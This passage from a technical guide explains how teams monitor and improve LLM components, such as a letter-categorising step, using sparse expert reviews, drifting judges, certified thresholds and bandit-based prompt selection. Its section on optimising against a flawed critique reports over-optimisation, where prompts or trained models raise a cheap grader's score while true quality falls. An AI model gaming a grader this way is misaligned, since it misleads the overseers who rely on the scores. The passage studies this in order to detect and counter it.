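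A monitor can also miss a problem because it averages over too many kinds of output. Li simulated a mild drop in quality that affected a single topic and that the cheap judge couldn't detect. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected the drop, even when a stronger judge rechecked 30% of the outputs. Separate monitors for each topic detected it at the same recheck rates. The team has to divide its false-alarm allowance among the monitors, so it should monitor only a few groups.

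### Labels that arrive late

Experts may take days or weeks to return a review. Podkopaev and Ramdas show that their monitor still works when labels arrive in delayed batches, but any delay postpones the alarm. If reviews take two weeks, detecting a rise to 15% takes five weeks instead of three.

Late labels can also bias the estimate if difficult letters take longer to review. Suppose the team samples 100 letters in a week. The experts return the 60 easy ones at once and find 3 wrong, so the first report gives an error rate of 5%. Two weeks later they return the 40 hard ones and find 7 wrong, which brings the rate for the whole sample to 10%. The team can avoid this bias by waiting until a week's batch is complete before adding it to the confidence sequence.

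The team must also assign each label to the pipeline version that produced the output. If the team changes the prompt on the 15th, a review that arrives on the 20th may concern a letter processed on the 12th, and that review belongs to the old version's sequence. The team should store the processing date and prompt version with every output. A learned review rule such as AAELI's can use late labels once they arrive, but it can't use them to change the review probabilities of letters it has already drawn.

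### A judge that drifts while the component does not

If a team uses the judge's flag rate as an early warning, that rate may change because the component has become worse or because the provider has updated the model behind the judge. Li distinguishes these causes with an anchor set, a fixed collection of outputs that people labelled before monitoring began. The current judge rescores one anchor at regular intervals, and a second betting process tests whether the gap between judge and human labels has changed. Changes in the component can't affect this gap, because the anchors and their human labels stay the same.

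When the main monitor raises an alarm, the system waits for a set number of outputs, called the guard window. If the anchor monitor has raised an alarm by the end of the window, the system attributes the main alarm to the judge, and otherwise to the component. The anchor checks have to be frequent enough to detect a changed judge before the window ends, or the system will wrongly attribute the alarm to the component.

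Li tested two real changes to the judge on data about the quality of model responses. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the system reached the correct verdict in all 60 runs. Giving the judge a stricter prompt also disturbed the main monitor, and with a guard window of 300 outputs the system correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. On a second dataset, made up of text summaries, the stricter prompt changed the scores more, and the system was right in all 240 runs.

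The letter team can do this more simply by using its 400 reviewed letters from last month as anchors. If the judge flagged 56 of the 400 last month and flags 28 of the same 400 now, the judge has changed. The stored labels also show whether it now misses more errors or raises fewer false alarms.

Li's rule attributes the change to the judge whenever both alarms fall within the guard window, but the component may have changed at the same time. Stable anchor scores don't rule out a problem either, because the judge may miss errors in new kinds of letter. In both cases the team needs fresh random reviews.

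## Deciding output by output when to call a reviewer

Weekly reviews can show the team that the category step is getting worse, but by then the misfiled letters have gone out. To stop individual errors, the software has to decide, as each output arrives, whether to send it on or call an expert first. How confident it must be to send an output without review depends on the costs of an expert call and a mistake.

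### A threshold from costs

Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, give a system +1 point for a right answer, −10 for a wrong one and −1 for calling an expert, who always knows the answer. If the system is right with probability *p*, answering alone earns on average

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−10) = 11*p* − 10.

Accepting the system's answer has a better expected score than the −1 for calling an expert when the answer's probability of being right, *p*, is above 9/11, or about 82%. If a wrong answer loses *L* points and an expert call loses *c*, the threshold is (*L* − *c*)/(*L* + 1). With *L* = 100 and *c* = 1, it rises to 98%. This scheme gives no point for an expert's right answer. A team that gives it the same +1 as the system's right answers should use a threshold of 10/11, or 91%, when *L* = 10 and *c* = 1.

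In the running example, 50% of flagged outputs and 96.5% of passed ones are correct. The 82% threshold lies between these two rates, so the experts should read every flagged output and no others.

| Experts review | Reviews | Errors that go out | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| 400 flagged outputs | 400 | 800 | 400 |
| All flagged outputs | 1,400 | 300 | 3,900 |
| All outputs | 10,000 | 0 | −10,000 |

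The best policy in the table needs three and a half times the monthly budget of 400 reviews and still misses 300 errors. The exact point values hardly matter, because the same policy is best whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is between 3 and 56 points. With that budget, the team can't apply the 82% threshold and has to send the experts the outputs most likely to be wrong. The calculation is still useful for arguing about the budget, since each extra review of a flagged output gains 3.5 points, even after the points deducted for the review.

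### Confident errors stay hidden

The 82% is how often the system is right, which can be far from the confidence it reports. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, had GPT-4-turbo choose which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, 72% of its choices matched people's, and its confidence was off by 22 percentage points on average, mostly because it was too high.

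Suppose 500 letters of a new kind arrive, and the system is 95% confident about them but right only 40% of the time. Answering alone loses 5.6 points per letter, or 2,800 in total, while calling an expert each time would lose 500. But 95% is above the threshold, so no expert sees these letters and nobody corrects the system's confidence. The simple threshold leaves out part of the value of calling an expert, because the expert's label may also improve later decisions.

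Theorists call this kind of feedback apple tasting, because a taster must bite into an apple to learn whether it is good. The learner sees the true label only when it predicts "1", which here means treating an output as wrong and sending it to an expert. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, credit Helmbold and colleagues with the first study of the problem in 2000. Their own learner chooses among candidate rules, one of which is always right. When the learner sees every label, the expected number of mistakes over *T* rounds either stays below a constant or grows in proportion to *T*. With apple-tasting feedback it can also grow like √*T*, so some problems become harder only because the learner doesn't see every label. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, let the learner choose the order in which it handles the cases. This makes another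 rate possible, in which mistakes keep increasing but no faster than the logarithm of the number of cases.

In label-efficient prediction, the learner makes a prediction and separately decides whether to request a label, so it can also check answers it is confident about. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) simulates 50,000 rounds of this setting (its "experts" are competing prediction rules). The learner did only slightly worse than one that collected every label, while using far fewer labels. This setting also fits the letter team, as long as it is willing to have reviewers check some outputs that look fine.

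### Learning which texts are safe

Réveillard and colleagues study a system that starts with no labels. Software turns each incoming text into an embedding, a list of *d* numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The system then guesses one of *N* labels or calls the expert, and it gets no feedback on its guesses. Its regret is the number of points it loses compared with a system that always answers correctly without help. An expert call adds 2 to it and a wrong guess adds 11.

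The analysis assumes that the texts are drawn independently from one fixed population. It also assumes that the texts with a given label form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. For each label, the Conservative Hull-based Classifier (CHC) keeps the convex hull of the texts the expert has given that label. In two dimensions, the hull is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. If a new text falls inside a hull, CHC assigns that label, and otherwise it calls the expert. Because the label's true region is convex, it contains the whole hull, so CHC never assigns a wrong label.

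With one-dimensional embeddings, expert calls quickly become rare. After *n* texts with a given label, the next one falls outside the hull only if it lies to the left or right of all the others. Each of the *n* + 1 texts is equally likely to be the leftmost or the rightmost, so the chance is 2/(*n* + 1). Adding up these chances over *T* texts and *N* labels gives at most 2*N* × ln(*T* + 1) expert calls on average. With five categories and 10,000 letters, the bound is 92 calls and a regret of 184.

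Réveillard and colleagues also prove that in one dimension, the regret of any method that must work for every possible position of the boundaries grows at least as fast as the logarithm of *T*. With five categories, the constants in the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of more than 200, so the bounds establish the growth rate without determining the number of calls. In *d* dimensions, the upper bound for CHC grows like (ln *T*)^*d*. The matching lower bound applies only to CHC, so another method might do better.

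If an adversary chooses the texts, every method has regret proportional to *T*. The adversary can always pick a text halfway between the nearest known examples of two labels. The system then has to pay for an expert or guess with a 50% chance of being wrong, and the next text is just as hard.

Text embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and CHC saves few expert calls on them unless the number of texts is exponential in the number of dimensions. Réveillard and colleagues propose two methods for this case whose guesses can be wrong.

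The Center-based Classifier calls the expert for every text until it has a good estimate of each label's centre, meaning the typical text for that label. From then on it always chooses the label with the nearest centre and never calls the expert again, so it can't detect a new kind of text. If the labels form well-separated clusters of equal size and *T* is at most e^*d*, the classifier's regret is at most proportional to *N* × ln *N*.

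The Generalized Hull-based Classifier (GHC) also uses hulls, but it can guess labels for texts outside them. It chooses a label if the distance to that label's hull is at most *τ* times the distance to any other hull. With *τ* = 0 it is the same as CHC, and with *τ* = 1 it almost always guesses once it has an example of each label. GHC has no proven regret bound, because its earlier guesses determine which texts are used to build the hulls.

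The table shows the average regret in simulations with five labels and 5,000 texts, each represented by a random point in a cube. Each result uses the best *τ* for its setting. Calling the expert every time would give a regret of 10,000.

| Dimensions | CHC, evenly spread | GHC, evenly spread | CHC, clustered | GHC, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 110 | 130 | 106 |
| 4 | 2,972 | 1,593 | 2,337 | 573 |
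| 10 | 9,489 | 5,233 | 8,821 | 23 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 9,559 | 10,000 | 23 |

More dimensions make the problem harder when the points are evenly spread. When they form clusters, GHC does better in high dimensions, probably because the random centres lie further apart in a larger cube while the clusters keep the same width.

Real questions fall between these extremes. Réveillard and colleagues sorted 7,365 Quora questions into 1,103 groups that each need one answer. The system received one example from each group and then handled the other 6,262 questions. Calling the expert every time would give a regret of 12,524. With the largest embedding model, GHC reduced this to 836 at *τ* = 0.90, which corresponds to at most 418 expert calls or at most 76 wrong guesses. The Center-based Classifier's best regret with the same embeddings was 3,289.

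These results depend heavily on *τ*. On the same questions, the regret was 1,476 at *τ* = 0.80 and 4,048 at *τ* = 1. The best value was 0.8 on these questions and on a second collection, and 0.3 on a third, where most groups contained a single question. Réveillard and colleagues could find these values because they knew every answer. A team using GHC on live letters doesn't see its wrong guesses, so it can't tell from ordinary operation that its *τ* is too high.

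Expert mistakes are another danger. If an expert puts one road-safety letter under bus fares, the bus-fares hull stretches towards it. The system then files road-safety letters inside the stretched part under bus fares without ever sending them to an expert, so no later label corrects the mistake.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Jung and colleagues set the threshold from a sample of human labels. They guarantee a limit on the error rate among the outputs that the system accepts, and they also limit the chance that an unlucky sample leads to a threshold that lets the error rate exceed that limit.

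Suppose the team fixes a confidence threshold, draws *n* outputs above it at random and has experts review them. If 5% of all outputs above the threshold were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be 0.95ⁿ. This is 5.1% for 58 reviews and 4.8% for 59, so the team needs at least 59 reviews, all without errors, to certify an error rate below 5% at 95% confidence. Allowing one error raises the number of reviews to 93, and allowing two raises it to 124. The team has to choose the number in advance, because adding reviews after a failed test would give it a second chance to pass.

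A set of outputs can meet the 5% limit and still fail the test. In the running example, 3.5% of passed outputs are wrong, and a random sample of 59 contains no errors only 12% of the time. The graded judge from the earlier example makes certification easier by separating 7,000 safe outputs, including 60 errors, from 1,600 doubtful ones. The safe outputs pass the 59-review test 60% of the time and the 124-review test 91% of the time.

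The team usually wants the lowest threshold that meets its error target, so the system can handle as many outputs as possible. But if the team tries many thresholds on the same labels and keeps the best, that one may have passed by luck. Jung and colleagues avoid this with fixed-sequence testing. They start at the strictest threshold, calculate an exact upper bound on the error rate, and move to lower thresholds until the bound exceeds the target. The procedure can accept too many errors only if it passes the first threshold in the sequence that is truly too low, and the chance of that is at most the agreed 5%. The first threshold tested must let through at least 59 of the labelled outputs, because with fewer the bound stays above 5% even if all of them are right.

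A random sample of 400 letters typically contains 280 safe outputs, 64 doubtful ones and 56 flagged ones. If the experts find 2 errors among the 280 safe outputs, the upper limit on their error rate is 2.2%, so the system may send safe outputs without review. Adding the doubtful ones brings the count to about 12 errors in 344 and the limit to 5.6%, which is too high, so the procedure stops there. Experts would still need to read the remaining 3,000 letters a month, which is seven and a half times what the budget allows.

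Jung and colleagues tested their method on summaries of online posts, using 500 labels to set the thresholds. They aimed for 90% agreement with people and allowed a 10% chance of missing that target. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the method met the target 90.8% of the time and accepted 55.7% of cases. Using GPT-4 to judge every case never met the target. Choosing the lowest threshold at which GPT-4 met the target on the 500 labels, without calculating an upper limit on the disagreement rate, succeeded in only 47.5% of splits. The method also saves money by using cheap models first and passing a case to a stronger one only if their confidence is too low. On Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85%, GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the accepted judgements.

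A weaker guarantee needs fewer labels. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) limits the error rate on average over all the label samples a team might have drawn. For a 5% limit, each accepted output that is right subtracts 0.05 from a running total, and each wrong one adds 0.95. A threshold qualifies if the total is −1 or lower, which takes only 20 labels if every output is right. But even then, the error rate could still be as high as 13.9% at 95% confidence. A department that sets its threshold once and uses it for months has reason to prefer the stricter guarantee, because its threshold depends on the one sample it drew.

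### Using the uncertain cases better

When the judge in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) is unsure, it searches the web and tries again, and leaves the case to people only if it is still uncertain. In one test on factual questions with a 20% error limit, searching raised the share of cases the judge could handle from 7% to 82%. With a 5% limit, the judges handled at most 21% of cases in any test, and often none. The method in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) produces a shortlist that contains the right choice with high probability, then chooses from it automatically only if it can certify the choice. For letters, a shortlist of two categories could make the expert's review quicker even when the system can't decide.

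### How a guarantee fails

The guarantee covers only outputs like those in the labelled sample. A new prompt, a model update or a drift in the letters can invalidate it. Two changes did little harm in tests. When Jung and colleagues set thresholds on replies from one group of chatbots and tested them on replies from another, the method still met its targets more than 90% of the time. The web-search method also stayed within its limits three months later, although many search results had changed. Neither test covered a new kind of error that the judge can't recognise.

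Searching for the best threshold can also weaken the guarantee. The theorem behind the web-search method covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the software tries many pairs and keeps the one that accepts the most cases. Badshah and colleagues therefore also report a stricter version that divides the allowed chance of failure by the number of pairs. With this correction, a team that tries 100 thresholds needs at least 149 clean reviews instead of 59.

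Methods of this kind don't always reach their promised success rate, even when the data doesn't change. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) reports tests in which such methods should have met their target in at least 90% of random splits. With one set of judges, its own method did so in 94.8% of splits on AlpacaEval but only 51.6% on HH-RLHF, another set of human preferences, and the competing methods did no better. A team should therefore check a threshold on labels other than those used to set it.

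The guarantee also applies only to the average error rate across all accepted outputs. The 60 errors among the 7,000 safe letters could all be in 200 letters written in Welsh. The overall error rate would still be 0.9%, but 30% of the Welsh letters would go to the wrong desk. If the department wants a guarantee for Welsh letters, it has to review at least 59 of them.

### Random checks on accepted outputs

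Once the system is running, reviewers label only low-confidence outputs unless the team deliberately has them review some of the others. The team can renew the guarantee only by randomly checking accepted outputs, so the review floor has to cover those too.

With 400 reviews, the team could send the experts 300 flagged outputs and 100 drawn at random from the 8,600 passed ones. The experts would then find about 154 errors a month, compared with 200 if they reviewed only flagged outputs. But if 1,000 new errors get past the judge, the experts can expect to find about 15 errors in the random sample, up from 3 or 4.

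## Improving prompts from sparse feedback

An expert who finds a letter about bus fares filed under road safety can send it to the right desk, but the category step will keep misfiling similar letters unless someone changes its prompt. The expert labels can guide that change, but 400 reviews a month are enough to test only a few prompts thoroughly, and a language model can write many more.

Raab and colleagues designed their software for this situation. Parker, Miracle and colleagues, at the same laboratory, had tried fixed prompts for dividing letters into separate comments and sorting them (*Testing Artificial Intelligence Tools to Streamline the Public Comment-Review Process*, 2024). One prompt worked well on a short letter with six models, but on a similar letter every model they tried extracted email headers and contact details instead of comments. They concluded that consistency was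 the first obstacle.

### Prompts as an unlimited set of options

In Raab and colleagues' software, a programmer describes a component by its input, output and a short statement of the task, and a language model writes complete prompts from this description. Raab and colleagues first showed the model earlier prompts with their ratings and asked it to improve on them. It often repeated the best one or mixed in parts of its own instructions, so they now have it write each new prompt independently.

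Choosing among these prompts is a bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler wants to find the machine that pays best, but every try costs money. Here each prompt is a machine, and the software can't try them all because the supply is unlimited. Raab and colleagues therefore add one "explore" option to the list of prompts already tried. When the software picks "explore", the model writes a new prompt, which joins the list.

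Each prompt has a loss *L*, the average penalty for its outputs so far, for instance 0 for a right output and 1 for a wrong one. The explore option's loss is the average of the losses of all the prompts tried. For each new output, the software picks option *i* with probability

exp(−*β* × *L*ᵢ) / (sum of exp(−*β* × *L*) over all options).

This is the softmax rule. With *β* = 0, every option is equally likely, and a larger *β* favours options with a low loss. Raab and colleagues care more about keeping the total loss low during use than about identifying the best prompt at the end, because experts have to correct every bad output.

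When *β* is small and the list has *n* prompts, the rule picks the explore option with probability about 1/(*n* + 1), so reaching *n* prompts takes about *n*(*n* + 1)/2 outputs. The software has tried about 13 prompts after 100 rated outputs and about 28 after 400, when each prompt has an average of only 14 ratings.

### How strongly the rule favours a good prompt

In their demonstration, Raab and colleagues raised *β* steadily from 0 to 1. Suppose the list contains one perfect prompt and nineteen with a loss of 0.5. The explore option then has a loss of 9.5/20 = 0.475. At *β* = 1 the perfect prompt's probability is

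1/(1 + 19 × 0.607 + 0.622) = 1/13.1 = 7.6%.

The software therefore uses the perfect prompt for only about 8% of outputs, compared with 4.8% if it chose blindly.

| *β* | Chance of the perfect prompt | Average loss per output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 0.475 |
| 1 | 7.6% | 0.461 |
| 6 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 88% | 0.06 |

With losses between 0 and 1 and *β* = 1, the best option is never more than 2.7 times as likely as the worst. (The scale matters. If the losses ran from 0 to 10, the same *β* would have the effect of *β* = 10 in the table.)

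The category step needs a much larger *β* because its prompts differ less. At *β* = 1, a prompt that fails 8% of the time is only 2% more likely to run than one that fails 10% of the time. Making it ten times as likely takes a *β* of 115, but then one extra error in 20 reviews makes a prompt about 300 times less likely to run, and a prompt whose first output is wrong will almost never run again. The team can raise *β* safely only as ratings accumulate. Raab and colleagues leave finding a better schedule to later work, and note that how well any such rule performs depends on how the losses of possible prompts are distributed, which nobody knows in advance.

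The component in the demonstration had to count the words in a sentence that contain "rare" letters, but its description didn't list those letters. The program knew the right answer and rated every output. Over 100 trials the average loss fell, and the software used the better prompts more often. The winning prompt gave J, X, Q and Z as examples of rare letters. (Raab and colleagues give the secret letters as Q, W, X and Z in one place and as J, X, Q and Z in another.)

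A visible fall is plausible even at *β* = 1 if the prompts differ enough. If half of them always succeed and half always fail, the rule ends up choosing a successful one 73% of the time. Prompts that guess the wrong letters probably fail on most sentences. But this was a single run with a computed rating for every output, so it doesn't show how well the rule works with only a few human ratings or with small differences between prompts.

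### A critique that learns from expert ratings

Because experts can't rate every output, Raab and colleagues add a second component, the critique, which rates the outputs of the first and explains its ratings. The critique has prompts of its own, and the software chooses among them by the same rule. When an expert rates an output that the critique has also rated, the critique's loss is

(expert's loss − critique's loss)².

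If the expert gives a summary a loss of 0.8, a critique that gives it 0.7 has a loss of 0.01, and one that gives it 0.3 has a loss of 0.25. The expert's rating thus helps evaluate both the prompt that wrote the summary and the prompt that judged it. The critique then rates all the outputs that no expert sees, and those ratings help choose among the summary prompts.

Squared error can favour the wrong critique when failures are rare. If the judge in the running example served as the critique, with a loss of 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass, it would disagree with the experts on 10% of outputs, giving a mean squared error of 0.10. A critique that gave every output a loss of 0.1 would have a lower error, 0.10 × 0.9² + 0.90 × 0.1² = 0.09, but it would rate all prompts the same and so could not help choose among them. Replacing the judge's 1s and 0s with the failure rate of each group, 0.5 for flagged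 outputs and 0.035 for passed ones, fixes this by lowering its error to 0.064. However, at *β* = 1 the software would use this graded critique only about 3% more often than the constant one.

The critique also works on single outputs. The component generates a version, the critique rates it, and this repeats until the ratings are high enough or stop improving. The highest-rated version goes on to the next step. This helps if the critique rates better versions higher, but it also favours versions whose mistakes the critique misses.

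### Records and batches

The software stores every output with its prompt and inputs, and records which later outputs depend on it. It can therefore attribute a rating to the prompt that produced the output, even if another prompt has since replaced it. An expert can also trace a doubtful category back to the extracted concerns and the original letter. But the record doesn't show which step caused an error, so the expert still has to rate each step based on the input it received.

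Raab and colleagues used the software to build CommentNEPA, which summarises letters about US environmental projects, extracts concerns with supporting quotes, sorts them into categories and summarises each category. It processes letters in batches of, say, 100, and experts can rate any of these outputs before the next batch runs with a revised mix of prompts.

Batches of 100 letters are too small for the team in the running example, which would have 100 batches a month and four reviews for each. At a failure rate of 10%, all four reviewed outputs would be right in 66% of batches, so most batches would give the software no examples of failure. With four batches of 2,500 letters, each revision could draw on 100 reviews.

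### What the tests of CommentNEPA measured

Raab and colleagues compared CommentNEPA with experts' earlier work on 1,616 letters from four projects. For quotes, precision is the share of sentences CommentNEPA quoted that experts had also selected, and recall is the share of sentences experts had selected that CommentNEPA also quoted. Precision and recall are defined the same way for the categories assigned to each letter.

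| Project | Letters | Quote precision | Quote recall | Category precision | Category recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fuel plant | 49 | 90.7% | 47.0% | 53.8% | 57.1% |
| Nuclear power plant | 82 | 58.0% | 30.1% | 37.0% | 42.0% |
| Migratory bird permits | 287 | 80.8% | 17.9% | 49.8% | 48.9% |
| Western solar plan | 1,198 | 72.7% | 23.5% | 35.7% | 50.7% |
| All | 1,616 | 73.7% | 23.1% | 38.1% | 49.9% |

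Quote recall may be low because experts often select long passages, while CommentNEPA looks for the sentences that best support each concern. But recall also fell as letters got longer, which could mean that the model misses concerns in long letters. The category figures also aren't directly comparable, because CommentNEPA can use one sentence for concerns in different categories, while the experts put each passage in only one.

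CommentNEPA ran without expert feedback in all these tests, so the critique rated the outputs with no expert ratings to correct it. The evaluation therefore doesn't measure the gain from sparse feedback, and Raab and colleagues list whether such feedback improves the system as an open question. They also report no run with fixed prompts, so the critique's own contribution is unknown. An earlier test without expert feedback, which PNNL presented in April 2025, used 250 letters from two of the projects and gave similar results, with a quote precision of 78–79% and a recall of 19–20%.

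Later material from the laboratory doesn't fill the gap. PNNL's *PermitAI*, a set of undated slides on the larger project, claims average time savings of 94%, costs 50 to 100 times lower and a speed of more than 2,500 comments an hour, across more than ten uses. These are the laboratory's own figures, and it also uses the slides to seek commercial partners. The slides describe the results as generally similar to experts' but contain no accuracy figures. The project's publication list, updated to April 2026, contains no newer evaluation of CommentNEPA. According to ExecutiveGov's *PNNL PermitAI Releases 2 Environmental Review Data Tools*, the team now considers its tools ready for real work.

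### The prompt that looks perfect by luck

Suppose the team has 20 prompts for the category step and reviews 20 outputs from each, which uses up all 400 reviews. Suppose also that every prompt fails 10% of the time, so there is nothing to choose between them. The chance that a given prompt gets through its 20 reviews without an error is

0.9²⁰ = 12.2%,

and the chance that at least one of the 20 does is

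1 − (1 − 0.122)²⁰ = 92.5%.

On average, between two and three prompts make no errors on the reviewed letters. The team picks one and reports that result, but the next month about 1,000 letters are put in the wrong category, as usual. Averaged over many such comparisons, the chosen prompt has a measured error rate of 0.4%, while its true rate is 10%.

A prompt that really is better can easily get lost among the lucky ones. If one of the 20 fails only 5% of the time and the others 10%, the team picks the better one in about 14% of contests, with ties broken at random. It does better with fewer candidates and more reviews of each. With four prompts, one of them failing at 5% and the rest at 10%, 50 reviews of each identify the better one about 65% of the time. That takes only 200 reviews. The catch is that a set of four is less likely to contain a better prompt in the first place, so the team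 needs good reasons for the four it chooses.

### Keeping fresh reviews for the final check

Measuring how good the winning prompt is requires labeling a new random sample of its outputs, because the team used the original 20 labels to choose it. The new labels didn't influence that choice, so the usual formulas for a random sample from one fixed prompt apply.

The team can, for instance, review ten outputs from each of the 20 prompts and keep the other 200 reviews for the winner. If every prompt fails 10% of the time, about seven of the 20 will still show no errors in their ten reviews. The team would then find about 20 errors in the 200 fresh reviews of the winner, with an interval of 6.6% to 14.9%, and so would have no evidence of an improvement.

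Reusing the selection labels is valid if the interval accounts for all 20 candidate prompts. As with the 20 districts, each limit must then hold with 99.75% confidence, which raises the upper limit after 20 clean reviews from 13.9% to 25.9%. That limit is too high to justify replacing a prompt that fails 10% of the time.

Reviews count as fresh only if they haven't influenced the choice of prompt. If the winner fails its check and the team tests the next-best prompts in turn until one passes, it is again using reviews to choose. With five attempts and a 5% chance each time of passing a prompt that is no better, the chance of a false success rises to 23%. To limit the overall chance to no more than 5%, a team can fix the number of attempts beforehand and divide the 5% among them.

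### Optimising against a flawed critique

The team could save reviews by letting the judge choose the prompt, since it can score thousands of outputs from every candidate. Small samples would then no longer be a problem, but the judge's blind spots would be. Suppose the current prompt fails 10% of the time and the judge flags 14% of its outputs. A new prompt fails 15% of the time, but its mistakes are more plausible, so the judge flags only 20% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones. Its flag rate is

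0.15 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 7.25%.

The flag rate has almost halved, but the number of misfiled letters has grown by half. The old correction of −4 points would lower the estimate further, so the team has to calculate a new one from reviews of the new prompt's outputs.

A search over many prompts tends to find such cases, because it rewards anything that lowers the flag rate. Ye and Benton (2026) studied this effect in a related setting in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. They changed the model rather than its prompt, using reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to make higher-scoring outputs more likely. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger one, to plan AI safety experiments. A cheap grader about as strong as the model being trained supplied the scores, and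 a much stronger model stood in for the human expert.

Training against the cheap grader alone led to over-optimisation. The expert's score rose at first and then fell within a few hundred steps, while the grader's score kept rising. Ye and Benton measured each method's improvement as a percentage of the gain from training directly on the expert's scores. Training against the cheap grader achieved 8% of that gain in the small model and 39% in the stronger one when stopped at the best point, which takes expert judgements to find.

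They then collected expert feedback during training and used it to update the grader, either by rewriting its instructions or by fine-tuning its parameters. For each method, the table shows the share of the improvement and how many times fewer expert judgements it used than direct training.

| Method | Small model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap grader, never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Grader with rewritten instructions | up to 35%, about 50 times fewer | about 35%, about 30 times fewer |
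| Grader fine-tuned on feedback | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |

The small model could reach full recovery with about a third as many judgements. Rewriting the grader's instructions was the cheapest method, but it brought no improvement in the stronger model, where the untrained grader was already fairly good.

The savings are large relative to a very large baseline of around 100,000 judgements. The small model's run with rewritten instructions still used about 3,000, which would take the letter team seven and a half months. Most of those judgements went into checking for over-optimisation and choosing between versions of the grader. Ye and Benton also tested only two tasks, with one or two runs of each method. A language model is probably also a more consistent expert than a group of people would be.

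Ye and Benton tried a method that rewrites the task prompt from written feedback, with budgets from hundreds to thousands of expert judgements. It achieved none of the improvement in the small model and 25% of it in the stronger one. Instructions may not be able to teach a small model to write good stories. The method is more promising for a category prompt that lacks a rule for letters with two topics, because the missing rule fits in a sentence.

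The experiments also show that feedback has to be recent. Ye and Benton restarted training from the original model with graders from different stages. Training did not produce the full improvement when the grader had feedback only on the original model's outputs, but it did when the grader had feedback on later outputs. This suggests updating the letter team's judge with labels from each new prompt, since labels from earlier prompts may not cover the new prompt's typical mistakes.

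### Scores and preferences

A right-or-wrong label is quick to give and is what the team needs to estimate a failure rate, but it doesn't help improve the prompt. To give a preference, the expert picks the better of two outputs for the same letter. This is often easier for summaries, where people may agree on which of two is clearer without agreeing on a score.

Preferences between outputs can be enough to choose a prompt. The method in *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* (2024) trains a small neural network on the comparisons so far to predict a hidden quality score for each prompt. In each round, a person compares outputs from the prompt with the highest predicted score and a second prompt that could plausibly be better. At the end, the method recommends the tried prompt with the highest predicted score. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026) studies similar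 methods for preferences that arrive late.

But a preference doesn't show whether the better output is good enough. If one prompt files a letter about bus fares under road safety and another files it under waste collection, the expert may prefer the first, but both are wrong. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, analyse this limit for estimating a quantity such as an average. Two models predict the answer for every item, and the team can buy either the true answer or a judgement of which prediction is closer. They prove that if true answers carry information that preferences lack, the estimate's variance grows without limit as the share of items with true answers approaches zero. The team therefore needs some true labels, however cheap preferences are.

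Their second result shows when preferences are worth buying. If a true label costs *c* times as much as a preference, the best mix for randomly chosen items includes preferences when

*c* > (information gained from a label)/(information gained from a preference),

where both gains are measured relative to the predictions alone. If a preference removes a quarter of the uncertainty that a label would remove, preferences pay once a label costs more than four times as much. For right-or-wrong checks of a category, an expert has to read the letter in either case, so the price difference is probably too small.

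Dong and colleagues tested their method on 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness, and estimated how politeness relates to cautious wording such as "maybe". When a label cost 20 to 200 times as much as a preference, buying both gave narrower intervals than buying only labels. However, the researchers calculated the preferences from the existing ratings, by checking which model's prediction was closer, instead of asking people. Real preferences contain mistakes, so they would probably save less.

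### Written comments and corrected answers

Written comments take longer to give than right-or-wrong labels, but they can point to the missing instruction, which no number of labels would supply directly. For example, if a reviewer writes "the main request is about fares, and road safety comes up only as an example", the team can write a rule to assign each letter by its main request.

Ye and Benton compared graders that learned from scores alone with graders that learned from the expert's written reasoning as well. Given as much data as the largest full-feedback run, the scores-only grader led to over-optimisation within 200 steps of every update, while the full-feedback grader supported the whole improvement. In a smaller run, comments achieved about 80% of the improvement, with or without scores. This is good evidence that explanations contain information that scores lack, but Ye and Benton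 count judgements rather than the time experts spend on them. If an expert needs five minutes to write a comment and one minute to give a verdict, a comment has to be as useful as five verdicts to justify the extra time.

A team can reduce reviewers' work by asking for comments only on wrong outputs. It then matters which outputs they review, because a random sample contains few errors. Ye and Benton found that choosing outputs on which the grader was unsure or disagreed with the expert improved the grader no more than choosing at random. But all their stories and research plans had strengths and weaknesses to comment on, whereas 90% of category assignments are correct.

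When a component chooses from a fixed list of answers, the expert can also record the correct one. Once the correct category is recorded for all 400 reviewed letters, the team can run any new prompt on them and count its errors without another review. Each of 20 prompts then gets 400 labels instead of 20. If every prompt fails 10% of the time, the best-scoring one will appear to fail about 7% of the time on average. That is still too low, but much less misleading than the 0.4% expected with 20 labels each. PNNL planned a related method for CommentNEPA, in which the software would infer feedback from experts' edits. Stored answers don't work for summaries, because a new summary can be good or bad in ways that the old correction doesn't cover.

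Stored answers also don't replace the final check. If the team wrote its new rule after reading comments on those letters, the prompt will do better on them than on next month's letters.

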